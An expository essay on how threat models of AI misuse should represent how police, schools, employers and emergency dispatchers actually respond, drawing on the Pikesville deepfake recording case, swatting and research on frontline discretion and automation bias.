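# How threat models of AI misuse should represent police, schools and employers as they really behave

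## What a misuse threat model assumes about the people who respond

A threat model of AI misuse describes who could use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm, by what steps, and which measures would prevent or reduce the harm. AI developers write threat models to decide what safeguards a system needs before and after release. The developer can take some of these measures itself, such as closing a user's account or training the system to refuse a request. Others depend on people the developer has never met, such as a dispatcher who decides how many officers to send to an emergency, a head teacher who decides whether to suspend someone over a photograph, or an accounts clerk who decides whether a request for payment is real. Anyone who relies on these people in a threat model is assuming something about how they behave, even if the assumption is unstated.

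"Misuse" here means using an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) separates it from "harm by design", which the developer intends, as with an app made to produce fake nude pictures. Hoffmann derived the distinction from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, by tracing the "chain of harm" in each case, the events leading from the use of an AI system to somebody's injury or loss.

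### From actor to harm

In an invented case, a fraudster uses an AI system to write an email in the name of a firm's supplier, asking the firm to send its next payment to a new bank account. An accounts clerk makes the payment, and the firm loses the money. The developer could have stopped the system from writing the email, the clerk could have telephoned the supplier on a number already in the files, and the bank could have held the payment. Each of these is a mitigation, meaning any measure that the modeller credits with preventing or reducing harm.

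Crediting a mitigation means lowering the estimate of harm because the mitigation is expected to work. Suppose a firm's clerks receive 100 fraudulent emails a year asking them to change a supplier's bank details, and calling the supplier exposes the fraud nine times in ten. If clerks check every change by phone, according to the firm's manual, a modeller who relies on the manual will credit the rule with stopping 90 frauds. If clerks actually call only half the time, the right figure is 45. The modeller can't learn from the manual how often clerks call, because its text would be the same in either case.

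### Barrier and means of harm

The clerk in this example is a barrier between the attacker and the harm, as is a police officer who arrests an attacker on the way to the target. But an attacker can also use an institution to cause the harm. In "swatting", a hoaxer reports a violent emergency at a victim's address so that armed police will go there. The hoaxer needs no weapon, because the danger to the victim comes from the officers. Similarly, a pupil who circulates a fabricated image of a teacher cannot remove the teacher from the classroom, but the school can, and may do so within hours.

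The same behaviour can make responders better at stopping harm and easier to use for causing it. Police who act quickly and forcefully are a better barrier against a real gunman, but they are also more dangerous when a hoaxer sends them. A school that suspends staff at the first complaint protects pupils from an abuser, but it also gives anyone with a grudge an easy way to hurt a teacher. Responders seldom know at the outset which situation they are in, and they can do harm while following their procedures exactly.

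A modeller who lists "police response" only under mitigations leaves out the harm police can cause. How much harm responders cause will be hard to learn from incident databases. Hoffmann points out that the AI Incident Database draws on journalism and so overrepresents events that attract attention. An armed raid on an innocent household is more likely to make the news than a suspension that a school quietly reverses.

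### Discretion at the front line

Police forces, schools and employers are frontline institutions, meaning that their staff deal directly with incidents and the people involved. The best-known account of how such staff work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, which covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who meet the public on the state's behalf.

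Lipsky's argument starts from working conditions. Demand for a public service always exceeds what its staff can handle, and improving the service tends to attract more demand, so caseloads stay heavy. The goals are vague or in conflict. An officer, for example, must keep order while respecting rights, and a teacher must attend to each child while managing thirty. Supervisors see the paperwork but rarely the encounter, so good work is hard to measure. Most of the people they serve cannot go elsewhere. Staff cope by rationing their time, sorting people into familiar types, and settling on shortcuts to get through the day's cases. Lipsky concluded that, for the citizen, these routines are the policy, whatever the legislature or the head office wrote.

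This is possible because frontline staff have discretion over how, when and whether to apply a rule to the case before them. Lipsky did not see this discretion as a defect that tighter rules would fix, because human situations vary too much for a rulebook to cover, and an officer who applied every rule to every case would finish very few of them.

In a threat model, "staff will check the complaint" therefore describes a rule, and how often staff actually check is a separate question of fact. Lipsky's theory is limited as evidence. He was writing about American public services in the 1970s, and extending the theory to recruiters and company help-desk staff is an analogy. They also work fast on thin information, but their managers can often measure more of what they do, and their customers can sometimes leave. The theory also predicts that practice will depart from the rule but not by how much,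 so a figure like the 45 in the example above has to come from observing clerks.

### Checks and their errors

Verification means checking whether a message, image, identity or claim is what it appears to be, as a shop assistant does by holding a banknote up to the light. Corroboration means seeking further evidence from a separate source before acting on the first piece. For example, a father whose son announces that school is closed tomorrow might ring the school. The two are easy to confuse when the evidence is a picture. Studying a photograph for signs of tampering is verification, while finding out where the person in it was that day is corroboration. A further source helps less when it tends to repeat the first one's mistake, as when the father rings another parent who heard the news from the same boy.

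Checks go wrong in two ways. In a false positive, someone treats an innocent person as guilty or a genuine report as fake, as when a shop alarm sounds for a customer who has paid. In a false negative, a real threat passes as harmless or a fabrication passes as genuine, as when the alarm stays silent while a thief walks out.

How likely an alarm is to be right depends on the base rate, the share of checked cases that really are what the check looks for. Suppose 1,000 people leave the shop and 10 of them are thieves. The alarm catches 9 thieves but also sounds for 5 in every 100 honest customers, or about 50 people. A guard who stops everyone who sets it off will stop 59 people, 50 of them innocent. If half the customers were thieves, about 95 in every 100 people the same alarm picked out would be thieves. Base rates also shape habits. A dispatcher whose callers have nearly always been honest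 learns to believe them, because that works on almost every shift, and a hoaxer relies on this habit.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without examining it properly. An everyday example is a driver who follows satellite navigation onto a road marked "closed". A person who accepts a software match between two faces without looking at the photographs makes the same mistake, but a stranger suffers the consequences.

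### Responders in published threat models

Published threat models more often leave out the people who respond than idealise them, though some do lean towards picturing police who arrive in time and clerks who always call back.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to assuming an idealised responder. It sets out how the company means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals skilled people across most non-physical work. The paper credits police forces, law, social norms and the military with being "fairly effective at preventing deliberate, severe harm", by intercepting attacks and by making punishment likely enough to deter them. It concedes "significant gaps and shortcomings", and argues that AI could upset this arrangement by giving more people the means to do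 harm and helping them evade surveillance while institutions take time to adapt. This is reasonable as a claim about whole societies, but the support cited for it, which includes Thomas Hobbes, Steven Pinker's history of violence and research on deterrence, is far removed from how a dispatcher handles one call at night.

When Shah and colleagues describe threat modelling, they name questions about the system's capabilities, the kinds of attacker and what an attacker would do with the system, but none about the people who would deal with the result. A later passage on "societal readiness" proposes AI tools for defence: faster repair of software flaws, attack detectors with fewer false positives, and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. But a watermark protects a school only if somebody there looks for it and knows what to do when they find it, and the proposals leave out that step.

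The omission is easiest to see where there is a formula. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer. Among its safeguards is a rule that suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests; in the worst cases an employee reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer tests the ban. A team of hired testers finds out how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time to the attacker's costs. The report to the authorities has no such test. The risk itself is

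R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time attackers put in, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The assistant's contribution is the difference between R with the assistant available and R without it.

The sum has no separate term for police, yet their work affects most of the other terms. Fear of arrest lowers *a*, interception lowers *p*, and a quick rescue lowers *D*. The experts who supply these numbers must assume something about how police behave, but the procedure doesn't require them to write it down. Clymer and colleagues leave society's own defences out of scope, but explain that they would enter the sum as a lower *D* or a lower *p*. They consider only reductions, but in a swatting case the police response is the reason *D* is above zero, and a heavier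 response raises it.

They acknowledge that their model suits some harms much better than others. It defines an attempt as more than two weeks' work by a novice, and it assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They add that a case of this kind is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to do significant harm. A single fabricated image is that sort of harm, and there AI mainly changes how convincing the image looks to the person judging it.

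The AI companies' current frameworks end at the point where the company hands an incident to outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff detect a safety incident, rank it, investigate and fix it, and then report it, if the law requires, to "appropriate authorities". It does not cover what those authorities do next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly covers what the company will do to its own systems, such as running classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and vetting certain users. For the gravest biological and chemical threats, it also promises to send policymakers recommendations on early detection and response. The company also shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

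The risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 relies partly on outside responders without saying so. The company gives biological weapons priority over chemical ones partly because a biological attack might come without early warning. It reasons that chemical attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, "providing detection opportunities". That may well be right, but it assumes investigators will notice that several small incidents are connected, and the passage gives no evidence of how reliably they do.

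The same report describes a check that looks sound on paper, a manual vetting process for users whom the company exempts from its classifiers. It puts the number of these users at a few hundred, apart from two large cases. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Outside vendors had done the vetting, and many of them had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the label for a category of chemical and biological attacker.

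AI companies' safety documents often leave out police officers and teachers deliberately. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Shah and colleagues limit themselves to severe harm, and Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risk and leaves the rest to other documents. The suspension of a teacher falls below all of these thresholds, and it would be unfair to fault the companies for idealising schools in documents that were never about schools. However, a per-incident threshold misses harms that are small but numerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models AI-enabled cyber harm, with a headline estimate of $67.90 billion, of which $49.65 billion comes from phishing, business email compromise and commodity malware. Phishing and email fraud usually succeed only if an ordinary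 employee believes a message.

That model also shows that responders can get too little credit. It counts gross harm and leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, although the same systems can help them find and repair weaknesses. Its makers admit that they judged, rather than measured, how mature AI defences are against common attacks. They want to replace their baseline figures with data from victim surveys, insurance claims and incident response records, which would reflect what responders actually achieve.

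Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, judge how likely a malicious use is in three stages: whether the system can do the thing at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone does it in practice. They set mitigation aside and trace likelihood to the system and to the attacker's skills, resources and intentions. But how well a system deceives also depends on the person being deceived. For example, an imitation of a manager's voice performs well if the help desk resets the password. Goldstein and Sastry list field experiments among the methods for the second stage, and researchers could run one with help-desk staff as the participants.

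There is little measurement of this kind yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". It rates procedures for responding to cyberattacks as relatively mature, but software for detecting AI-generated content as still at an early stage. Someone trying to judge a suspicious image would need the detection software.

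## Tracing an incident through an institution and finding evidence for each step

To estimate how often clerks actually telephone a supplier, a modeller first has to know when the call should happen, who would make it and what else that person is doing at the time. The practical way to learn this is to follow an incident through the institution, from when someone there hears of it until the staff have finished with it.

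### The response path

The route an incident takes through an institution is its response path, which has five steps. Suppose a parent emails a school to say that a pupil has threatened her son. Receipt happens when a secretary opens the email. Ranking is deciding how soon to deal with it, given everything else that came in that morning. Checking is whatever staff do to find out whether the report is true, such as talking to both children. Action changes somebody's situation, for instance when the head sends the accused pupil home. Correction is what staff do as they learn more, which may mean lifting the suspension, amending the pupil's record and telling everyone who heard the first version.

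At each step the modeller answers five questions.

1. Who decides? The answer should be a role, such as "the secretary on the front desk". "The school" hides the person whose workload and training matter.
2. What can that person see? A dispatcher hears a voice and reads a number on a screen, but cannot see the house.
3. How long do they have before they must act, or before somebody else acts for them?
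4. What does delay cost them? This means the decision-maker's own costs, which can be very different from the costs to the person accused.
5. What happens if they skip the step? Sometimes a colleague catches the omission later. Often nothing happens, and the file looks the same as if they had done the work.

When there is no evidence for an answer, it is better to enter "unknown" than a line from the procedures manual, so that readers can see where the estimate is weak. The order of the steps also needs evidence. Manuals usually put checking before action, but staff may act first and check afterwards, and the diagram should show the order they actually follow. If several institutions handle the same incident, each needs its own path, with a mark wherever one institution waits for another.

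### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024 people around Baltimore began sharing a recording of what sounded like Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, insulting Black students and Jewish parents. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had faked it with a voice-cloning website. Police documents, court hearings and a local newspaper, The Banner, cover nearly every step of what followed.

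The two men were already in conflict. According to the charging documents, which The Banner reported in April 2024, Eiswert had started investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien had authorised to his roommate for coaching a team the roommate never coached. Eiswert had also talked to Darien about not renewing his contract.

On 16 January somebody using a Gmail account sent the clip to three teachers, including Darien himself. Another teacher forwarded it to a student "who she knew would rapidly spread the message", as the police put it, and to news media and the civil rights organisation NAACP. The clip was on social media about 30 minutes after the email, according to the prosecutors' account in *Life will never be the same* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025).

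The next day the clip was all over the internet. The school district removed Eiswert at once and gave two administrators his job. Police interviewed him the same day, and he told them the clip was an AI fake and that he suspected Darien. The Banner's first report quotes a message to the school community in which the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, called the statements in the clip "deeply disturbing" but said the district could not yet confirm that the recording was real. Anyone who skimmed the message could have thought the district had already decided Eiswert was guilty.

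Experts examined the clip at several points. Eiswert's union says it gave the district a forensic analysis within 48 hours, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. The district declined to comment on the lawsuit. WMAR describes the analysis as proof, but according to the lawsuit, which K-12 Dive quotes, the experts thought the clip was fraudulently compiled and "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools". In March The Banner consulted two outside specialists. Siwei Lyu's laboratory at the University at Buffalo ran the clip through five detection methods. Four rated it AI-generated with 99% certainty and the fifth with 74%. Lyu warned that such tools are less reliable than fingerprints or DNA and that a court would want other evidence too. The police also consulted two professors. Catalin Grigoras found traces of AI generation, with background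 noise added afterwards, and Hany Farid found that somebody had spliced several recordings together.

Billy Burke, who led the union, doubted the clip from the start without using any software. Lake quotes his reasons in *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*. The speaker seemed to be in a conversation, yet nobody else was audible, and there was no school noise. Grigoras's finding that background noise had been added makes the second clue less reliable. Burke also represented Eiswert, so the district had some reason to discount his opinion. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic, told The Banner in January that he had seen executives and public officials blame AI when denying remarks attributed to them. A district that accepted every such denial would eventually leave a real offender in charge of a school.

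Ordinary detective work led police to Darien. Google records that they subpoenaed tied the Gmail account to an internet address belonging to one of his relatives and to his own phone number. The records count as corroboration because they would point to the same person however convincing the clip sounded. Police also found evidence on his phone that he had searched for voice cloning, but unlocking the phone took them nine months.

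Police arrested Darien on 25 April, 99 days after the clip went viral, and announced that the recording was a fake. When a reporter asked why the district had taken three months to clear Eiswert publicly, Rogers replied that the district had always said it could not vouch for the recording and had asked people not to rush to judgment.

The table lists the district's steps in the order they happened. The entries on the consequences of waiting are inferences from the events.

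| Step | Who decided | What they could see | Time | Cost to them of waiting | If skipped or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Three teachers, one of them the maker | An audio file from a Gmail address | About 30 minutes before the clip was public | Almost none | One teacher sent the clip to a student and the press |
| Ranking | District leaders | The clip and the public anger | Hours | Blame for ignoring racism | Nobody skipped it |
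| Action | District leaders | The clip and perhaps Eiswert's denial | Immediate | Keeping the apparent speaker in charge of students he seemed to despise | Nobody skipped it |
| Checking | District investigators, detectives, experts | Audio, email and telephone records | About 14 weeks | Little, with Eiswert already out of the building | Eiswert's removal rested on the clip alone |
| Correction | Police and the superintendent | The result of the police investigation | No deadline | Little | Eiswert stayed under suspicion |

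If the union's account is right, the district received an expert opinion on about day 2, but the public correction came on day 99. A threat model could correctly assume that the district had access to forensic analysis and still overestimate its effect. The analysis came too late to prevent Eiswert's removal and did not end it in the next 97 days. There may have been good reasons for the silence, since the opinion came from Eiswert's side and included the word "possibly", detectives were still tracing the email account, and Darien was still on the staff.

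Even so, removing Eiswert relieved the pressure on the district within a day, and each week of waiting after that hurt him but did little harm to the people who could have cleared him. When delay harms the accused much more than those who could clear them, a modeller should expect fast action and slow correction, whatever the policy on investigations says.

The case also shows why a model has to state what a check is meant to detect. The district's first response was a false negative as a check for fabrication, since a fake passed as genuine, but a false positive as a check for staff misconduct, because an innocent man lost his post. If the model doesn't state the purpose of the check, two modellers could classify the same event differently without noticing.

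Eiswert received threats, and the police guarded his house. He never returned to Pikesville as principal and now runs a middle school in the same county. The school received so many angry calls that the front desk struggled to handle ordinary calls from parents. Teachers who thought the recording was real worried about hidden microphones. One staff member began taking sensitive phone calls in a parked car. Eiswert sued the district, Darien and two teachers, and the case ended in a settlement whose terms The Banner could not obtain.

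In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant does not admit guilt but accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict. The charge was disturbing school operations, which carries at most six months, and the judge sentenced him to four. On 10 November 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 20 years for sexually exploiting eight boys, according to WBFF's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). Investigators found evidence of those crimes when they searched his home and devices over the recording, but they are separate offences. An estimate of deterrence based on this case should therefore use the four-month sentence, which came more than a year after the offence. In March 2024 Melba Pearson, vice chair of the American Bar Association's Criminal Justice Section, could not think of any charge that would fit. A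 Maryland law that took effect in October 2026 now makes some uses of deepfakes a crime, according to Fox Baltimore's *Former High School AD at center AI scandal pleads guilty* (2026).

The same district had also failed earlier, when it hired Darien. The Banner found at least 29 false claims on four of his job applications, and Florida's education department had flagged him for "test or document fraud" in a teacher-screening database in 2016. Rogers maintained that the district had followed its hiring process, but she promised to close the loophole that had let him in. This suggests that staff could follow the process and still fail to catch him.

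### Evidence beyond a single case

The Pikesville case proves that an incident can move through an institution in this order. But like the cases in incident databases, it is known because it made the news, so it can't show how often incidents follow this path.

To find evidence for each step, a modeller needs studies of many cases, and some kinds of study are stronger than others. The best evidence on what makes staff act differently comes from audit experiments, followed by records of cases assigned to staff nearly at random, because both compare similar cases handled by staff doing their real jobs. The best evidence on how often staff carry out a step comes from systematic observation, followed by independent inspection of case files. Simulator experiments rank below all four because the participants know that nobody will get hurt, and experiments with written scenarios rank lower still.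 The weakest evidence is what staff say they would do and what the manual tells them to do. The ranking depends on the step. Researchers cannot ethically send armed police to a false emergency, for example, so a simulator experiment may be the best evidence available for that step.

In an audit experiment, researchers send institutions requests that are identical except for one detail and compare the responses. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 American public offices, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs' offices. They signed some emails with names common among white Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. Staff answered 72% of the emails with white-sounding names and almost 4 percentage points fewer of those with Black-sounding names. The names were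 the only systematic difference, so they must have caused the gap.

With about 9,500 emails in each group, the margin of error on the measured gap is roughly 1.3 points either way. If a single district ran the same study with 100 emails in each group, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to distinguish a real gap of 4 points from chance.

Whether an institution replies is also a crude measure of what its staff decide. For *The Unequal Distribution of Opportunity* (2022), Olsen, Kyhse-Andersen and Moynihan wrote to all 1,698 Danish primary schools in the name of a father who wanted to move his child there. Fathers with typical Danish names and fathers with Muslim names got replies about equally often. But schools gave a clear yes to 25% of the fathers with Danish names and 15% of those with Muslim names, and asked the Muslim fathers more follow-up questions. If the researchers had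 counted only replies, they would have reported equal treatment. With managers' consent, the same design could measure whether a school office calls a parent back before releasing a pupil's records, but not why a clerk did or didn't call.

Some institutions create natural experiments because their rules for allocating work leave nobody free to choose the case. *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force?* (Hoekstra and Sloan, 2022) uses 1.6 million emergency calls from two American cities where dispatchers have no discretion over which officer goes. Officers of different races therefore ended up at similar calls in the same neighbourhoods. White officers increased their use of force much more than minority officers did in neighbourhoods with more minority residents. The paper estimates that Black civilians were 55% more likely to experience force than they would have been if white officers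 had scaled up force as minority officers did.

Such records show how much depends on who happens to take the case, which an average for the whole force hides. This variation matters for misuse because an attacker who can ring a help desk repeatedly will eventually reach its most lenient clerk. The comparison is valid only where cases are assigned close to randomly, not where experienced officers choose the harder calls or a head gives the most difficult class to a particular teacher.

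Official records also omit complaints that staff never write up, and only someone observing the staff can detect these gaps. *Production of Crime Rates* (Black, 1970) drew on the notes of 36 observers who accompanied patrol officers in Boston, Chicago and Washington for seven weeks in 1966. In 554 encounters, a victim complained of a crime and no suspect was present. The officers wrote an official report in 64% of them, 72% for felonies and 53% for lesser offences. When a victim preferred to settle the matter informally, the officers always agreed. A modeller working only from the files would miss the other 36% of complaints. The officers may have behaved better with an observer in the car, though the researchers tried to limit this by telling them that the study was about citizens' behaviour. Because the figures are sixty years old, they are better evidence that the gap between complaints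 and records can be large than of its size today.

Inspectors can measure how often police fail to record reported crimes without accompanying officers, if they have a source that the staff under inspection did not write. For *Crime-Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014), Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, sampled more than 8,000 reports from the public and checked whether each had led to the crime record it should have. It estimated that forces failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them, about one in five, to be wrong. This review provides rare evidence about the correction step, where staff can introduce errors as well as remove them.

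Simulators let researchers stage events that would be too dangerous or too rare to wait for. Their best-known use with police is in studies of shooting, where wrong information from a dispatcher changes what officers do. A study of airline pilots is more useful for understanding how people check information. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put experienced pilots in a flight simulator and had the cockpit computer falsely warn of an engine fire while no other instrument showed one. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, although pilots had said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. About two thirds later remembered supporting signs that had never been there. The sample was only about 25 pilots, but the result is a good reason to distrust interviews as evidence of how people check, because staff can sincerely describe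 a check they do not carry out and later sincerely remember having done it.

### Staff who receive advice from AI

The person at the checking step increasingly sees output from software, such as a score for how likely a recording is to be fake or a list of possible matches for a face. A threat model usually counts the software and the person as two safeguards, but whether they amount to two depends on what the person does when they disagree with the software.

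Automation bias would make a person accept an AI system's output regardless of their own view, whereas selective adherence means following the advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested which of the two occurred among 124 Dutch street-level police officers. The officers read up to three realistic scenarios in which a mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, advised them how to fence off the area of a crime. The advice either agreed or disagreed with the officer's own professional judgement, and came with or without an explanation. Across 294 responses, officers trusted and followed the advice that matched their judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

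Software won't correct officers' mistakes if they follow it only when it agrees with them. Suppose an officer choosing between two options is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a tool is right in 90. If the officer follows the tool only when it agrees, the officer will still be right in 70. The tool may change the officer's confidence, but it doesn't change any decisions, so a modeller should not count it as a further check. An officer who always followed the tool would be right in 90 cases, but would also repeat all of its errors.

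Selten and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that officers' discretion could stop faulty advice from doing damage. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it varied whether the advice matched the officer's view, and an officer who rejects unwelcome advice will reject it even when it is right. The sample is also small enough that the experiment may have missed a modest effect of explanations.

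Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three larger experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about renewing teachers' contracts, using a prediction about each teacher from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information contradicted the prediction. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 people, repeated that result and added the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, again with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert.

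The selective adherence disappeared in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the timing explains this. A scandal had recently broken over Dutch authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and it may have put the civil servants on their guard. If so, the behaviour a modeller wants to measure can change with the news, and a figure from one year may not hold the next. But the samples also differed in other ways, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the scandal from that of professional training.

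Experiments from 2025 found people much more willing to follow AI recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without a recommendation, or with an unbiased one, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they did too, in up to 90% of cases. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, recruited 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination.

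These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Dutch officers already had a view of their own, which the advice either matched or didn't. Wilson's participants were comparing applicants of similar quality, so they had little reason to prefer one, and the recommendation settled the choice. If this reading is right, a threat model should record how strong an opinion the person at each checking step is likely to hold already. A recruiter on the hundredth similar application will tend to accept the software's choice. At Pikesville, where former colleagues were sure Eiswert would never say such things and many students were sure he had, a detector's score of 74% might have left everybody more convinced of what they already thought. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly by varying the strength of the prior opinion.

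Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves discretion between managers, frontline staff and citizens rather than removing it. The paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. If a manager sets the score above which a case counts as urgent, the manager has taken over part of the ranking step, so the response path should name both the manager and whoever does the rest of the ranking. Goldsmith and Yang also describe a drawback of removing discretion. Rigid rules such as mandatory arrest make staff more predictable, but they require staff to act even where acting does harm. A modeller will be tempted to prefer predictable staff because they are easier to put into a calculation.

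The best evidence that discretion corrects errors comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that a technical fault temporarily produced wrong scores for some cases. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This evidence deserves more weight than responses to a written scenario because the workers were making decisions about real families.

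*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. The algorithm alone would have sent Black children's cases for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. When the workers decided, the gap was 9 points. The study could not establish which children were really in danger, so the smaller gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions. In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole report and adjusted for things they knew the score left out. They could do so because they had time to think and information of their own, including what the caller had told them. The hotline results are no guide to what a clerk will do with only the software's verdict and no time to think about it.

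## Emergency calls: how police act before they can check

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could consider a whole report before deciding whether to investigate a family. US emergency operators often have seconds to decide how urgent a 911 call is. Armed officers may reach the address before anyone knows whether the caller told the truth.

### From the call to the door

Neusteter, Scaffidi and colleagues report that Americans make at least 240 million 911 calls a year, and found that basic facts about what happens between a call and an officer's arrival were unknown. Jessica Gillooly, a sociologist who has worked as a call-taker, gives one of the few close accounts in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (2020). She describes how a call-taker asks questions, interprets the answers and picks an incident type from a list in the dispatch software.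 Each type carries a priority level, which affects how many cars go, how fast they drive and what the officers expect to find. A dispatcher, who in some centres is also the call-taker, radios a summary to the officers.

A call can fit more than one type. Grant's profile of Gillooly gives the example of a mental health call that could be a "suicidal subject", a "welfare check" or an "emotionally disturbed person", in descending order of priority. The software requires a type and radio messages have to be short, so a caller's doubts are easily left out.

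Gillooly shows this happening in a July 2009 call from Cambridge, Massachusetts. A woman reported that two men had pushed their way into a house. She said she didn't know what was going on, mentioned that the men had suitcases, and twice suggested that they might live there. When the call-taker asked whether they were breaking in, she declined to say so, but he treated it as a break-in anyway. The dispatcher told officers that two suspects had "barged their way" into the home and left out the caller's doubts. One of the men was the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr., who had come home from a trip to find his door jammed. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there and arrested Gates after an argument. Gillooly acknowledges that a more cautious dispatch might not have prevented the arrest.

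In Cleveland in 2014, a caller reported a male with a gun in a park but said he was "probably a juvenile" and the gun was "probably fake". Here too, the dispatcher left out both details, and an officer shot dead Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol.

These callers were honest, but a false report reaches officers the same way. Staff could catch it by questioning the caller, ringing somebody at the address, or looking up earlier calls. The dispatcher could tell officers that the report is doubtful, and the officers could watch from a distance before they approach. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) describes a February 2026 hoax aimed at the home of a gaming company employee whom hoaxers had targeted before. A note on the address might have warned the call-taker, but deputies only found out that the report was false when they got there.

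### Why staff send officers first

Suppose *q* is the probability that a call is true, *L* the harm from holding back when it is true, and *C* the harm from sending officers when it is false. Sending officers does less expected harm when

q × L > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently q > C / (C + L)

If failing to respond to a real shooting is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, sending officers makes sense whenever the chance that the call is real is above 1/101, or about 1%. The ratio of 100 is invented, but any large ratio gives a low threshold, so sending officers to a call that is probably false can be the right decision.

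Call-takers also have personal reasons to over-respond. Gillooly writes that underestimating an incident exposes them to liability and discipline, and that their training treats over-response as the safer mistake. In older studies that she cites, officers downgraded between 20% and 40% of crime calls from some centres once they reached the scene. Call-takers at a centre in Fairfax, Virginia, did resolve nearly half of all calls without sending police, but a reported shooting is presumably among the calls they are least likely to handle that way.

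The weak point in this reasoning is that *C* depends on how police respond. It is small if two officers park down the street and knock, and much larger if a team arrives expecting a gunman. Even if staff send officers to every such call, what they tell the officers and how the officers approach can reduce the harm from a false one.

Judging callers by how they sound is unlikely to help police spot hoaxes much, because a hoaxer can act upset and some people in real trouble sound calm. *From 911 Caller to Suspect* (Bean et al., 2026) found that participants were less suspicious of callers who seemed urgent and emotional. Police, unlike laypeople, found male callers more suspicious than female callers with the same script.

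### What officers bring with them

Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested how much information from dispatch affects an officer's decision to shoot. He put 306 working officers, one at a time, through a firearms simulator with a laser pistol. All of them heard a dispatcher describe a possible trespasser looking into the windows of a house. Some officers, chosen at random, were then told that the man appeared to be holding a gun. Others were told that he appeared to be talking on a phone, and a control group of 100 heard no update. On the screen, a man with his hand in his jacket pocket suddenly pulled out a phone and pointed it at the officer. For about half the officers, he pulled out a handgun instead.

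Among officers who saw the phone, 62% shot the man when told about a gun, compared with 28% of the control group and 6% of those told about a phone. These figures come from *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a summary from Taylor's university. Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the 34-point gap between the first two figures has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. Even the low end, about 16 points, is a large effect.

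The officers did not seem to notice the influence of the dispatch information. Taylor told the Inlander that they often said they had decided because of how the man's hand moved, and that none of them mentioned what dispatch had told them. Like the pilots who remembered warning signs that were never there, they would be unreliable sources on what they had checked.

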